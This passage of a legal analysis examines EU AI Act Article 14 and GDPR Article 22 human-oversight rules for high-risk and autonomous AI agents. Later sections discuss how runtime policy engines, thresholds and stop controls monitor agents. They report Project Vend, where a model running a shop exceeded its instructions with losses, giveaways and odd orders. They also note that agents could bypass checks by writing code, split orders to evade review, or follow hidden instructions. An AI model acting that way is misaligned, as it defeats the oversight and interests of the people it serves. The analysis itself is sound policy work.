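Annex III does not list buying and selling as such. The table applies the rules to thirteen decisions. It marks an answer "draft" if the Commission's examples or explanations support it, and "inference" if it follows from the wording of the Act or from a comparison with those examples.

| Decision | High-risk? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's system scores a consumer and sets the interest rate | Yes | It assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one process | Draft |
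| A bank's system scores a limited company for an overdraft | No | It does not evaluate a natural person | Draft |
| A credit agency's system produces the score on which a phone company refuses a customer | Yes | Telecommunications are an essential service | Draft |
| A landlord's system screens prospective tenants | Yes, if it scores their ability to pay; otherwise probably not | Housing is essential, but a system that looks only at references or pets does not assess creditworthiness | Draft on payment; inference on the rest |
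| An insurer's system prices life insurance | Yes | Annex III lists this use | Draft |
| An insurer's system prices car insurance | No | Only life and health insurance count | Draft |
| A health insurer's system rejects a claim | No | Handling claims is neither risk assessment nor pricing | Draft |
| A platform's system deactivates a tutor | Yes | The effect is to end the work relationship | Draft |
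| A company's agent orders parts from another company | No | Buying goods is not a listed use | Inference |
| A company's agent chooses a freelance designer by ratings | Probably | It selects a natural person for work | Inference |
| A consumer's agent buys shoes | No | Shopping is not a listed use | Inference |
| An online shop's system sets a different price for each customer | No | Retail pricing is not a listed use | Inference |
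| A smart contract releases payment when a parcel arrives | No | Code that follows fixed rules is not an AI system, and payment on delivery is not a listed use | Inference |

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on the technology. If a smart contract used an AI system to decide whether a borrower should get a loan, that system would be high-risk, whether or not the contract then paid out the money automatically.

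A consumer who uses a shopping agent privately is not a deployer and has no oversight duties, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The same person becomes a deployer when using the agent to buy stock for a small business.

The provider of a consumer agent has no such exemption. An agent that also compares plumbers and books one does much the same as the platform that ranks self-employed providers for consumers, and if millions of people use it, it may have as much influence over who gets work. The provider might therefore have to design it for oversight, but no deployer would have to appoint an overseer. The Commission does not discuss this case.

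### When a listed system escapes

Article 6(3) contains an exception, which the European Commission calls the filter. A provider can treat a system with a listed purpose as not high-risk if the system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a job applicant's bar membership number against the official register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a manager's promotion report without changing the recommendation.
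- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An audit of anonymised hiring decisions is an example.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by compiling attendance records that employees entered themselves.

None of these applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. A personal credit score and the tutoring platform's performance score both involve profiling. The filter therefore rarely exempts systems that decide whom to contract with or whose contract to end. It mostly exempts supporting software, such as a tool that schedules job interviews.

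The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. It must record its reasons before selling the system or putting it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor the deployer then has the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A market surveillance authority can later disagree and require corrections, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

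Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. One of its examples is a system that ranks job candidates. Recruiters can review or override the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. In another example, a person formally reviews background checks on applicants, but applicants labelled "high risk" may be excluded before anyone opens their file.

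Without this rule, a provider could take a system out of the high-risk category, and so avoid Article 14, by promising the human oversight that the article is meant to secure. Nobody would then have to check whether the reviewer had the information, authority or time to disagree with the system.

The human role can still help show what task the system performs. A tool that gives a case handler the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, because the case handler has to apply them to the case. The tool is no longer preparatory once it recommends an outcome for a particular applicant, even if the case handler makes the final decision.

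### Several agents, one system

A company could also try to divide a high-risk task among several agents, but the European Commission would treat the agents as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one agent might collect a loan applicant's bank statements, another calculate a score, and a third send the contract. The first agent's task is preparatory when seen separately, but an agent that would qualify for the filter on its own no longer does when it is part of such a chain.

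The draft excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not materially influence the individual case. The third agent is hard to classify under this test. The lender could call it separable because it acts after the decision and does not influence it. But if the lender has configured the agents to go from application to signed contract without a break, it seems better to treat sending the contract as part of how the system grants credit. A lender that buys an ordinary electronic signature tool from another company still has a reasonable argument that the tool is separable.

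Whether the third agent belongs to the high-risk system affects what the overseer must be able to stop. If it does, Article 14 requires controls over sending the contract as well as over the score. If it doesn't, the provider must still enable the overseer to override the score, but the lender decides whether to hold the contract until the overseer has had a chance to do so.

It is also unclear who counts as the provider when the agents come from three companies. A lender that builds a credit-scoring system from general-purpose agents may well have changed the agents' intended purpose and so taken on a provider's duties under Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this question.

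### Does an all-purpose agent bring ordinary purchases under Article 14?

The best argument for applying Article 14 more widely depends on how providers advertise their systems. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent is a general-purpose assistant that its provider advertises as able to handle any business task. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission considers such a system to be intended for high-risk uses as well, unless the provider consistently excludes them. On this view, the assistant would be high-risk because it could score job applicants. Article 14 would then apply whenever the assistant is in use, including when it orders bearings.

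A court may reject paragraph 12 if it is challenged. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its "specific context and conditions", and a provider that claims its assistant can do anything has specified very little. The Commission also relies on whether a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", although it has just said that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

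Article 25 creates a further difficulty because it makes a company responsible as a provider if the company turns a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into one that is. If every general-purpose system without consistent limits were high-risk from the start, this rule would apply only where the original provider had excluded high-risk uses. That reading is possible, but narrow for a rule that expressly mentions general-purpose systems.

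An argument for paragraph 12 is that a provider should not benefit from forbidding use for recruitment in its terms of service while selling its assistant to personnel departments. This argument is much weaker against a provider that merely advertises its assistant in general terms.

Even if the assistant is high-risk, the compliance assessment may not cover its purchases. In paragraph 297, the Commission considers systems that produce credit scores for several purposes, only some of them high-risk, and concludes that the assessment "should be limited to the intended high-risk purpose". If the same principle applies to an all-purpose assistant, the provider must show that people can oversee it when it scores job applicants, but not when it orders bearings.

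The remark concerns credit scores, and the Commission did not repeat it in the general part of the draft, where it discusses systems with many purposes. But the reasoning also applies outside credit. Annex III selects particular uses because of their risks, and it would be odd to subject a harmless use to the same checks just because the software could also do something dangerous. Authorities will probably apply the principle more widely.

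Paragraph 297 makes little difference for most purchases. An order for too many bearings costs the manufacturer money but does not threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so the provider would have to do very little even if Article 14 covered such orders.

The two approaches differ when a purchase is dangerous. A care home might use the same assistant to order medicines, and a wrong order could harm residents. Article 14(2) refers to the system's intended purpose as a whole. If the provider advertised the assistant for any task, that purpose would include purchasing, so the provider should consider the risk. Under paragraph 297, the provider could ignore the risk because ordering medicines is not a listed use. The wording of the Act should prevail over non-binding guidelines, but this argument works only if paragraph 12 is right that the assistant is high-risk.

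Paragraph 297 also leaves the deployer's position open. It limits the assessment of the "requirements" for high-risk systems, which fall mainly on providers, and does not mention deployers' separate duties. Read literally, Article 26 would oblige the manufacturer to appoint a competent overseer for an assistant that only buys bearings. That overseer might have nothing to do, since the provider's instructions would cover only the high-risk uses. An authority is unlikely to insist on the appointment.

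The provider can also prevent paragraph 12 from applying by presenting the assistant as a tool for purchasing goods and clearly excluding Annex III uses in all its materials. A manufacturer could then receive the same software, with the same power to spend its money, but have no claim to any of the controls that Article 14 describes. Marketing is a poor basis for deciding whether purchases need oversight, and it lets providers easily avoid the controls.

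### Extending the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by the uses already listed.

Systems used in car insurance and systems that reject health insurance claims could probably meet the first condition, because they concern essential private services. The Commission would still have to show that the risk was great enough. Purchasing between companies fits none of the areas, so bringing it under Article 14 would normally require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

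When the European Commission assesses whether a use is risky enough to add to the high-risk list, it has to consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Autonomy can therefore count in favour of adding a use, although it does not decide whether a system is high-risk today. The Commission reviews the list every year. It can also remove uses under certain conditions, and change or add to the conditions of the filter, so it could narrow the scope of Article 14 as well as widen it.

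## When does data protection law require a human in the decision?

Article 14 probably does not cover a system that rejects health insurance claims or a fraud filter that blocks an honest applicant's loan. Both can still fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 has applied since May 2018 and restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without real human involvement. It applies with or without AI, so it also covers a program with a fixed rule to refuse everyone who has an unpaid phone bill.

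Article 22(1) of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that this paragraph is a ban in principle. A business without an exception therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains, although the word "right" suggests that someone has to object first. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the ban with human dignity, because nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision".

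### Which effects are serious enough?

Most guidance on Article 22 goes back to the guidelines known as WP251, which the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, adopted in February 2018. The Working Party gave the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, which covers the tutor whose contract the platform's system ended. A person refused a loan has no contract to cancel, but the refusal still counts as a similarly significant effect. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

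The Working Party thought that Article 22 could also apply if an online shop set a different price for each customer and prohibitive prices in effect barred someone from buying a product, though few shops set prices that high.

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so Article 22 does not apply to the manufacturer's order for bearings or to a bank's automated refusal to lend to a limited company. A sole trader can rely on the Article because he or she is a natural person.

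### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

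On that argument, Article 22 would have protected hardly anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender that did could not have explained the score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

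The Court did not define how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for Article 22 to apply to the agency. If the lender checks income and existing debts itself and treats the score as one factor among several, the agency may fall outside Article 22. The Court's reasoning should also apply to a fraud filter run by an outside company if its warnings nearly always lead to rejection.

If the score is a decision, the agency needs an exception to the ban, but it has no contract with the applicant. The exception for contracts may still apply, because it refers to a contract with "a data controller". The lender is also a controller, since it decides why and how to use personal data.

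### When does a person's involvement count?

The ban in Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so businesses can avoid it by having a person take part. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated "where it is carried out without human intervention". If that wording is read literally, one click by an employee would be enough to avoid the ban.

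The Working Party wrote in WP251 that a business cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should also consider all the relevant data.

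In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court considered the reviewers' role little more than symbolic. Uber had to prove that its reviewers influenced the decisions, so stating that its team checked every case was not enough.

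Later guidance focuses more on how people work in practice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a person to a process does not in itself make it safe and can create false confidence. In its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority says that time pressure and badly designed screens, among other things, can undermine a review. Outside the EU, the United Kingdom has put "meaningful human involvement" into statute. According to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

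These sources support five criteria. If the lender wanted a credit officer's involvement to take its refusals outside Article 22, it would have to show the following:

- The officer has the authority to approve a loan that the system would refuse, without asking a manager first.
- The officer has the competence to judge credit applications and knows what the score leaves out.
- The officer sees the information behind the score, such as income, debts and the applicant's own explanations, and not just a red or green light.
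- The officer has enough time. Someone who reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.
- The lender has evidence that the officer's reviews do change outcomes.

WP251 expressly supports the first three criteria. The fourth, time, follows from the third, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 72 seconds. The fifth is more a matter of proof than a legal condition. A low rate of changed decisions may mean that the system is accurate, so no particular percentage can show whether the human review is meaningful. But if an officer has confirmed 20,000 refusals in a row, a court will want to know why. The lender could answer with the results of a forced-error test like AESIA's.

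Under *SCHUFA*, an applicant might argue that if the officer reads the file but relies heavily on the score, the score is still the decision and the officer's review is irrelevant. This argument seems weaker when the same company does the scoring and the lending. The Court was worried about a gap between two businesses, neither of which could give the applicant full protection. A lender that runs its own scoring system can both explain the score and change the result, so it makes more sense to ask whether the officer's review was meaningful. If the officer always follows the score, the decision counts as automated on either approach.

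### When may a business decide without anyone?

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases: when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

The exception for contracts applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The Working Party interpreted this strictly, writing that a decision is not necessary if the business could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. It gave the example of an employer that receives too many applications to draw up a shortlist practically without first sifting them automatically, in which case automation could be necessary. In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's general rule about data needed for a contract in a similar way in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21). It held that the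 processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. A business that automates decisions to save on staff is unlikely to meet that standard on that ground.

Consent has to be freely given. A lender that considers only applicants who agree to an automated decision leaves them little choice. It would have a much stronger case that consent was freely given if it also offered a decision by an employee, on the same terms and without a long wait.

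Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. An insurer whose system rejects claims based on medical records cannot rely on the contract alone. It needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. These conditions often protect the patient better than the AI Act does.

### What can the affected person demand?

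If a business relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected can obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer needs the same authority and competence as someone who takes part before the decision. According to WP251, the reviewer should also consider any new information the person supplies.

This right applies only after the decision, and only if the person asks. The GDPR normally gives the business a month to respond, and Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A loan applicant can perhaps wait that long, but a tutor who depends on income from the platform's lessons may not be able to. The reviewer can also confirm the original result.

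It is difficult to contest a decision without knowing the reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went to the Court of Justice.

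The Court held that the GDPR's right of access entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that the system would have approved the €8,000 loan if they had owed €2,000 less on credit cards.

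Trade secrets do not defeat this right automatically. A company that invokes them must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. (The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation.)

The Amsterdam court also ruled on drivers' access to information. Six Uber drivers asked how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, and drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. Turki reports that the court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

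### How does Article 22 differ from Article 14?

| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The provider, with related duties for the deployer under Article 26 | The controller, such as the lender |
| Who can invoke it? | Authorities enforce it; it gives a rejected applicant no right to a review | The affected person, as well as authorities |
| When does a human act? | Someone must be able to intervene while the system is in use, but need not look at any particular case | Before the decision, if the business wants to avoid the ban; afterwards and on request, if it relies on a contract or consent |
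| Which decisions are covered? | Those of high-risk systems, even if the system only advises | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Are companies protected? | It gives them no rights, and systems that score only companies are not high-risk | No |
| When does it apply? | From December 2027 for Annex III systems | Since May 2018 |

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but a scoring system stays high-risk under the AI Act even if an officer checks its results carefully.

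Complying with one Article therefore does not guarantee compliance with the other. If the lender's overseer has the abilities listed in Article 14(4), the AI Act may allow refusals that nobody reviews. Under the GDPR, each of those refusals is still a solely automated decision, so the lender needs an exception for it.

### The refused loan

In the loan case, no employee reads the application, so the refusal is a solely automated decision. It also has a significant effect, so the ban applies unless the lender qualifies for an exception.

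The lender will probably rely on the contract. It has to assess creditworthiness before it lends, and it can argue that customers expect an instant answer and that it receives too many applications for its staff to read. But it could let the system approve loans on its own and send the refusals to a credit officer. Most successful applicants would still get their money quickly, and the others would get a human decision the next morning. That alternative makes it hard to see why automated refusals are necessary. The argument for necessity is stronger for a lender whose system refuses tens of thousands of people a week, since reviewing every refusal might be impractical.

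If the exception does not apply, the refusal is unlawful even if the lender offers an excellent human review afterwards. If it applies, the applicant can send a new payslip, ask for an explanation and require an officer to reconsider the case. An authority can fine the lender and the applicant may claim compensation for damage, but Article 22 does not oblige the lender to grant the loan in either case. Consumer credit law provides a separate right to human review.

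### Would the proposed reform remove the need for a human?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal has not become law, and it is separate from the Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Parliament must adopt its own position before talks can begin. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament should adopt that position in February.

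The Commission wanted to replace the right with a statement that decisions "may be" solely automated in the same three cases. The exception for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal moved away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism.

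The second change matters more than the first. If it no longer matters that a human could make the decision, the lender does not have to explain why a credit officer could not handle refusals. It only has to show that it needs some decision about creditworthiness before it lends, which every lender can show. The accompanying recital would still require the lender to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare them with a decision by an employee.

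The Council's drafts have softened this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft appeared to drop all the changes to the structure of Article 22. The compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject" and removes "regardless of whether" from the Article. It keeps the rights to human intervention, to state a view and to contest the decision. Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, regrets in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the clarification about human alternatives now appears only in Recital 38.

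The recital could still have considerable influence, because the GDPR does not define "necessary" and courts may well use the recital to interpret it. The recital states that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating. The May text of the Article supports the opposite reading, because under it the automated "processing" must be necessary, whereas under the current Article the "decision" must be. A lender plainly needs to decide whether to lend, but it is less obvious that it needs a computer to do so. If the final law keeps both the recital and the May wording of the Article, the Court of Justice will probably have to reconcile them.

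Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to the Uber case. As Turki describes their study, Uber could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a person could have made the decision instead. The amendments would weaken the drivers' position less than this suggests, because Uber lost on whether its reviewers' involvement was meaningful, and the amendments don't change that test. Drivers would also still have the right to a human review after being deactivated.

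The researchers also fear that workers will find it harder to obtain evidence. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which might include a driver's request made to prepare a lawsuit. In its May text, the Council of the European Union instead required the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Wanting evidence for a claim should not be abusive in itself, but a recital in the same text gives as an example of abuse a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A platform in a dispute with its drivers would probably quote that recital.

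## What counts as meaningful intervention when a system acts without being prompted?

Data protection authorities and courts developed their tests of human involvement for people who are given a case to decide, such as a credit officer with a loan application. The authorities and courts ask whether that person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result. An AI agent that starts work on its own may never give anyone a case to decide. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent predicts one night that bearings will run short and sends an order, its overseer may first learn of the order from the supplier's confirmation.

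Article 14 probably does not cover the parts-buying agent, because buying parts is not a listed high-risk use. It does cover high-risk systems that act unprompted, such as the tutoring platform's system. Both raise much the same difficulties, which are easier to calculate for purchases.

### Who starts and who decides

A request makes oversight easier because the person who made it knows what the result should look like and roughly when to expect it. Without a request, an overseer first has to find out that the agent is acting, and then judge the action against a general aim such as "keep the factory supplied".

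Agents that act without being prompted are already on sale. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can act proactively for their users. They browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts users connect. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, including those in the European Economic Area.

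An agent can start a task unprompted and still leave the decision to a person. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, the Dot shows the order details and waits for approval before ordering. At the launch in September, OpenAI said that unrequested background research used read-only tools, which can look things up but not change anything. Users could also write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and could watch and redirect the work as it happened.

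OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product that also asked for permission before consequential actions, but that product worked on tasks the user had set. The user of a Dot may have to approve something they never asked for, from a selection the agent has already made. In the demonstration, the user sees two meals but not the restaurants the agent left out. This hardly matters for dinner, but an overseer who sees only the winning quote for a supply contract does not have enough information to disagree.

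### Long chains of small steps

Some mistakes appear only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or a marginal topic. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern but would not see it in any single refusal. Similarly, a purchasing agent that always takes the cheapest quote could leave a manufacturer dependent on one supplier.

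In other cases, one step is harmful only because of an earlier one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they can leak confidential data. An overseer who approves the email without knowing what the agent has read cannot judge the risk.

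### What happened in Project Vend

Gardhouse and colleagues recount Project Vend, a set of trials in 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in an office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, with the goal of making a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but by the end of the month it had lost money. It had repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for a lower price.

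Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Today's models are much more capable, and a few small shops cannot show how often a buying agent exceeds its instructions, but the trials do help show when a person would have had to step in. One cube sold at a loss did little damage, so a weekly check of the sales would have been enough to correct the price in time, but it would not have prevented the loss of the PlayStation. The *Journal* trial also suggests that a company should not rely on good results from one workplace when it moves an agent to another, where people may put different pressure on it.

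### Do stop buttons and rollbacks work for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify those events in advance. An agent that works in new situations will often meet events that nobody foresaw. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible once the agent has done something irreversible.

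They add that agents can act faster than people can follow and can pass work on to other agents. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may also not know enough about that model to make the agent's behaviour understandable. Even where close oversight is possible, it costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

The argument about foreseeable events applies more to automatic switches than to the "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e), because a person can press a button for a reason nobody anticipated, such as live fish on the order list. But that person has to be looking at the list. If the overseer relies on alerts instead, somebody must decide in advance what triggers them, so the same argument applies.

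The argument about rollbacks is also somewhat too broad, because Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt "in a safe state", not to return to an earlier one. For a purchasing agent, a safe state could mean that it sends no new orders, keeps its drafts and lists everything it has already sent. The provider still has to consider where in a chain of actions a halt could occur. If someone stops the agent after it has dropped the old bearing supplier but before it has ordered from a new one, the factory may run out of bearings.

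Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Reversal is one of several options, so the provision does not require every output to be reversible. Contract law determines whether a buyer can still withdraw an order that has reached the supplier. If an output cannot be reversed, the overseer needs a chance to override it before it takes effect. The objection is therefore a good argument for human control before an agent acts, but it does not show that agents can never comply with Article 14.

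### Checks before irreversible actions

Nannini and colleagues similarly consider later review insufficient for irreversible actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, if the provider finds through its risk management that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system should then ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, offer an undo function where technically feasible, and let the deployer adjust what the agent may do alone.

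This requirement therefore does not apply to an action just because it is irreversible. A payment for bearings may be impossible to recall, but it threatens nobody's rights. The notice that ended the tutor's contract is a stronger case for confirmation in advance, because the platform can restore the tutor's account a week later but not the lessons the tutor has missed.

They would also set the level of human control for each action. For instance, a credit score close to the approval threshold needs more attention than one far from it. They acknowledge that no existing software fully does this. To keep approvals from stopping all work, they propose pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While an order for bearings waits, the agent could still buy paper, but it could not book the lorry to collect the bearings. Once the overseer decides, the software would check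 the dependent steps again, since prices or stock may have changed.

Kaptein and colleagues describe how a company could enforce such rules while an agent is running. The agent submits each action it proposes to a separate program, the "policy engine", before carrying it out. The engine compares the action with the company's rules, taking into account what the agent has already done, and gives each rule a probability *p* that the action would break it. It then combines the results into a single score:

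*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the risks are independent, *v* is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a person to decide, or blocks it and ends the task. One sample rule stops a high-risk agent from taking any external action until its record shows a human approval.

Under this formula, ten rules that each give a probability of 5 per cent produce a combined score of 40 per cent, so a company that keeps adding rules may end up sending its overseer many harmless orders. Kaptein and colleagues recognise the problem and advise companies to test new rules in a mode that only records the results. The probabilities are also still largely theoretical. In the software the paper describes, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.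 The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan both work for Kyvvu, which develops the software.

The comparison with simpler controls is convincing even without data. Telling an agent never to spend more than €500 makes a larger purchase less likely but cannot prevent it. Removing its access to payments prevents every purchase, including useful ones. An outside check can stop a particular purchase, as long as the agent cannot write and run code that bypasses it.

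Kaptein and colleagues do not consider human approval sufficient either. They write that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". The reviewer may face too many requests, each with too much material to read, and start approving them automatically.

### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person exercises control mainly before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person specifies what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand control back. Afterwards, the person looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the specification.

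The manufacturer might tell its agent to keep four weeks' supply of bearings, use only approved suppliers, prefer reliable delivery to small savings, and check with a person if a price has risen by more than 20 per cent. After a month, the overseer might notice that the company increasingly depends on one supplier and cap that supplier's share. Some commercial products already offer part of this. OpenAI's announcement of Presence, its agents for businesses, says the customer decides what an agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

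Under this approach, a company can write detailed limits and file regular inspection reports without changing anything the agent does, a weakness Baum and colleagues discuss as the "illusion of control". They think their framework makes this pretence easier to recognise, but they do not claim that it prevents it. An auditor could ask when an inspection last led the company to change a limit. If the limits have stayed the same for a year while prices and suppliers have changed, the inspections probably achieve little.

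They also accept that current agents may not follow such a specification reliably. If so, they argue, companies should postpone using these agents for high-risk purposes. They leave open whether going ahead would breach Article 14, because the answer under its "commensurate" test depends on the case.

### How much can people review?

Suppose a company's agent places 2,000 orders a day and a proper review of one order takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, which is 12.5 people working eight hours each without breaks. The company may have bought the agent to avoid employing that many people.

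Reviewing only the largest 2 per cent, or 40 orders, takes one person two hours. The company cannot know which orders are the largest until the day is over, so in practice it would set a threshold in euros based on past orders and hold everything above it. The workload would then vary from day to day, and reviewing 200 orders above the threshold would take one person ten hours.

This arrangement leaves 1,960 orders a day that nobody looks at. If the agent pays €15 too much on each, the company loses €29,400 a day without any order reaching the threshold. The agent could also split a large order into several small ones and so avoid review, even if nobody intended this. A cheap order can also be dangerous, as when a care home's agent orders the wrong medicine for €12.

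The threshold can depend on the type of action rather than an amount of money. The company could require approval for the first order from any new supplier, or for any product that could injure someone. The tutoring platform could let its system rank tutors but hold every termination for human approval. Nannini and colleagues report a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority, under which an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The rule addresses hidden instructions in emails or websites that could make an agent disclose data or act against its user's interests.

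The overseer could instead review 40 orders chosen at random after the agent has sent them, which also takes two hours. If 1 per cent of all orders are wrong, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one of them is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Over five days it rises to about 87 per cent, but by then the agent has sent around 100 wrong orders. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop any particular one, because a single dangerous order has only a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample. Treating these figures as detection rates assumes that the overseer recognises every wrong order, which is optimistic.

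If the overseer has only a stop button, the effectiveness of oversight depends on how soon they notice a problem. An agent that works around the clock at a steady pace sends about 670 orders between midnight and 8 a.m.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four arrangements for this agent against the standard in Article 14(4), although that Article probably does not apply to ordinary purchasing.

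| Arrangement | What can a person change, and when? | Can the overseer override a particular output, as in Article 14(4)(d)? | Can the overseer intervene or stop the system, as in Article 14(4)(e)? | Does the overseer have the information and time to intervene meaningfully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Any order, before the agent sends it | Yes | Yes for orders, but halting the agent's other work needs a stop control | Only if the company employs enough reviewers |
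| Approval above a threshold | Orders above the threshold before they go out, others only afterwards | Yes above the threshold; below it, only if the overseer finds the order in time or can reverse it | Only with a separate stop control | Yes for the 40 orders, no for the other 1,960 |
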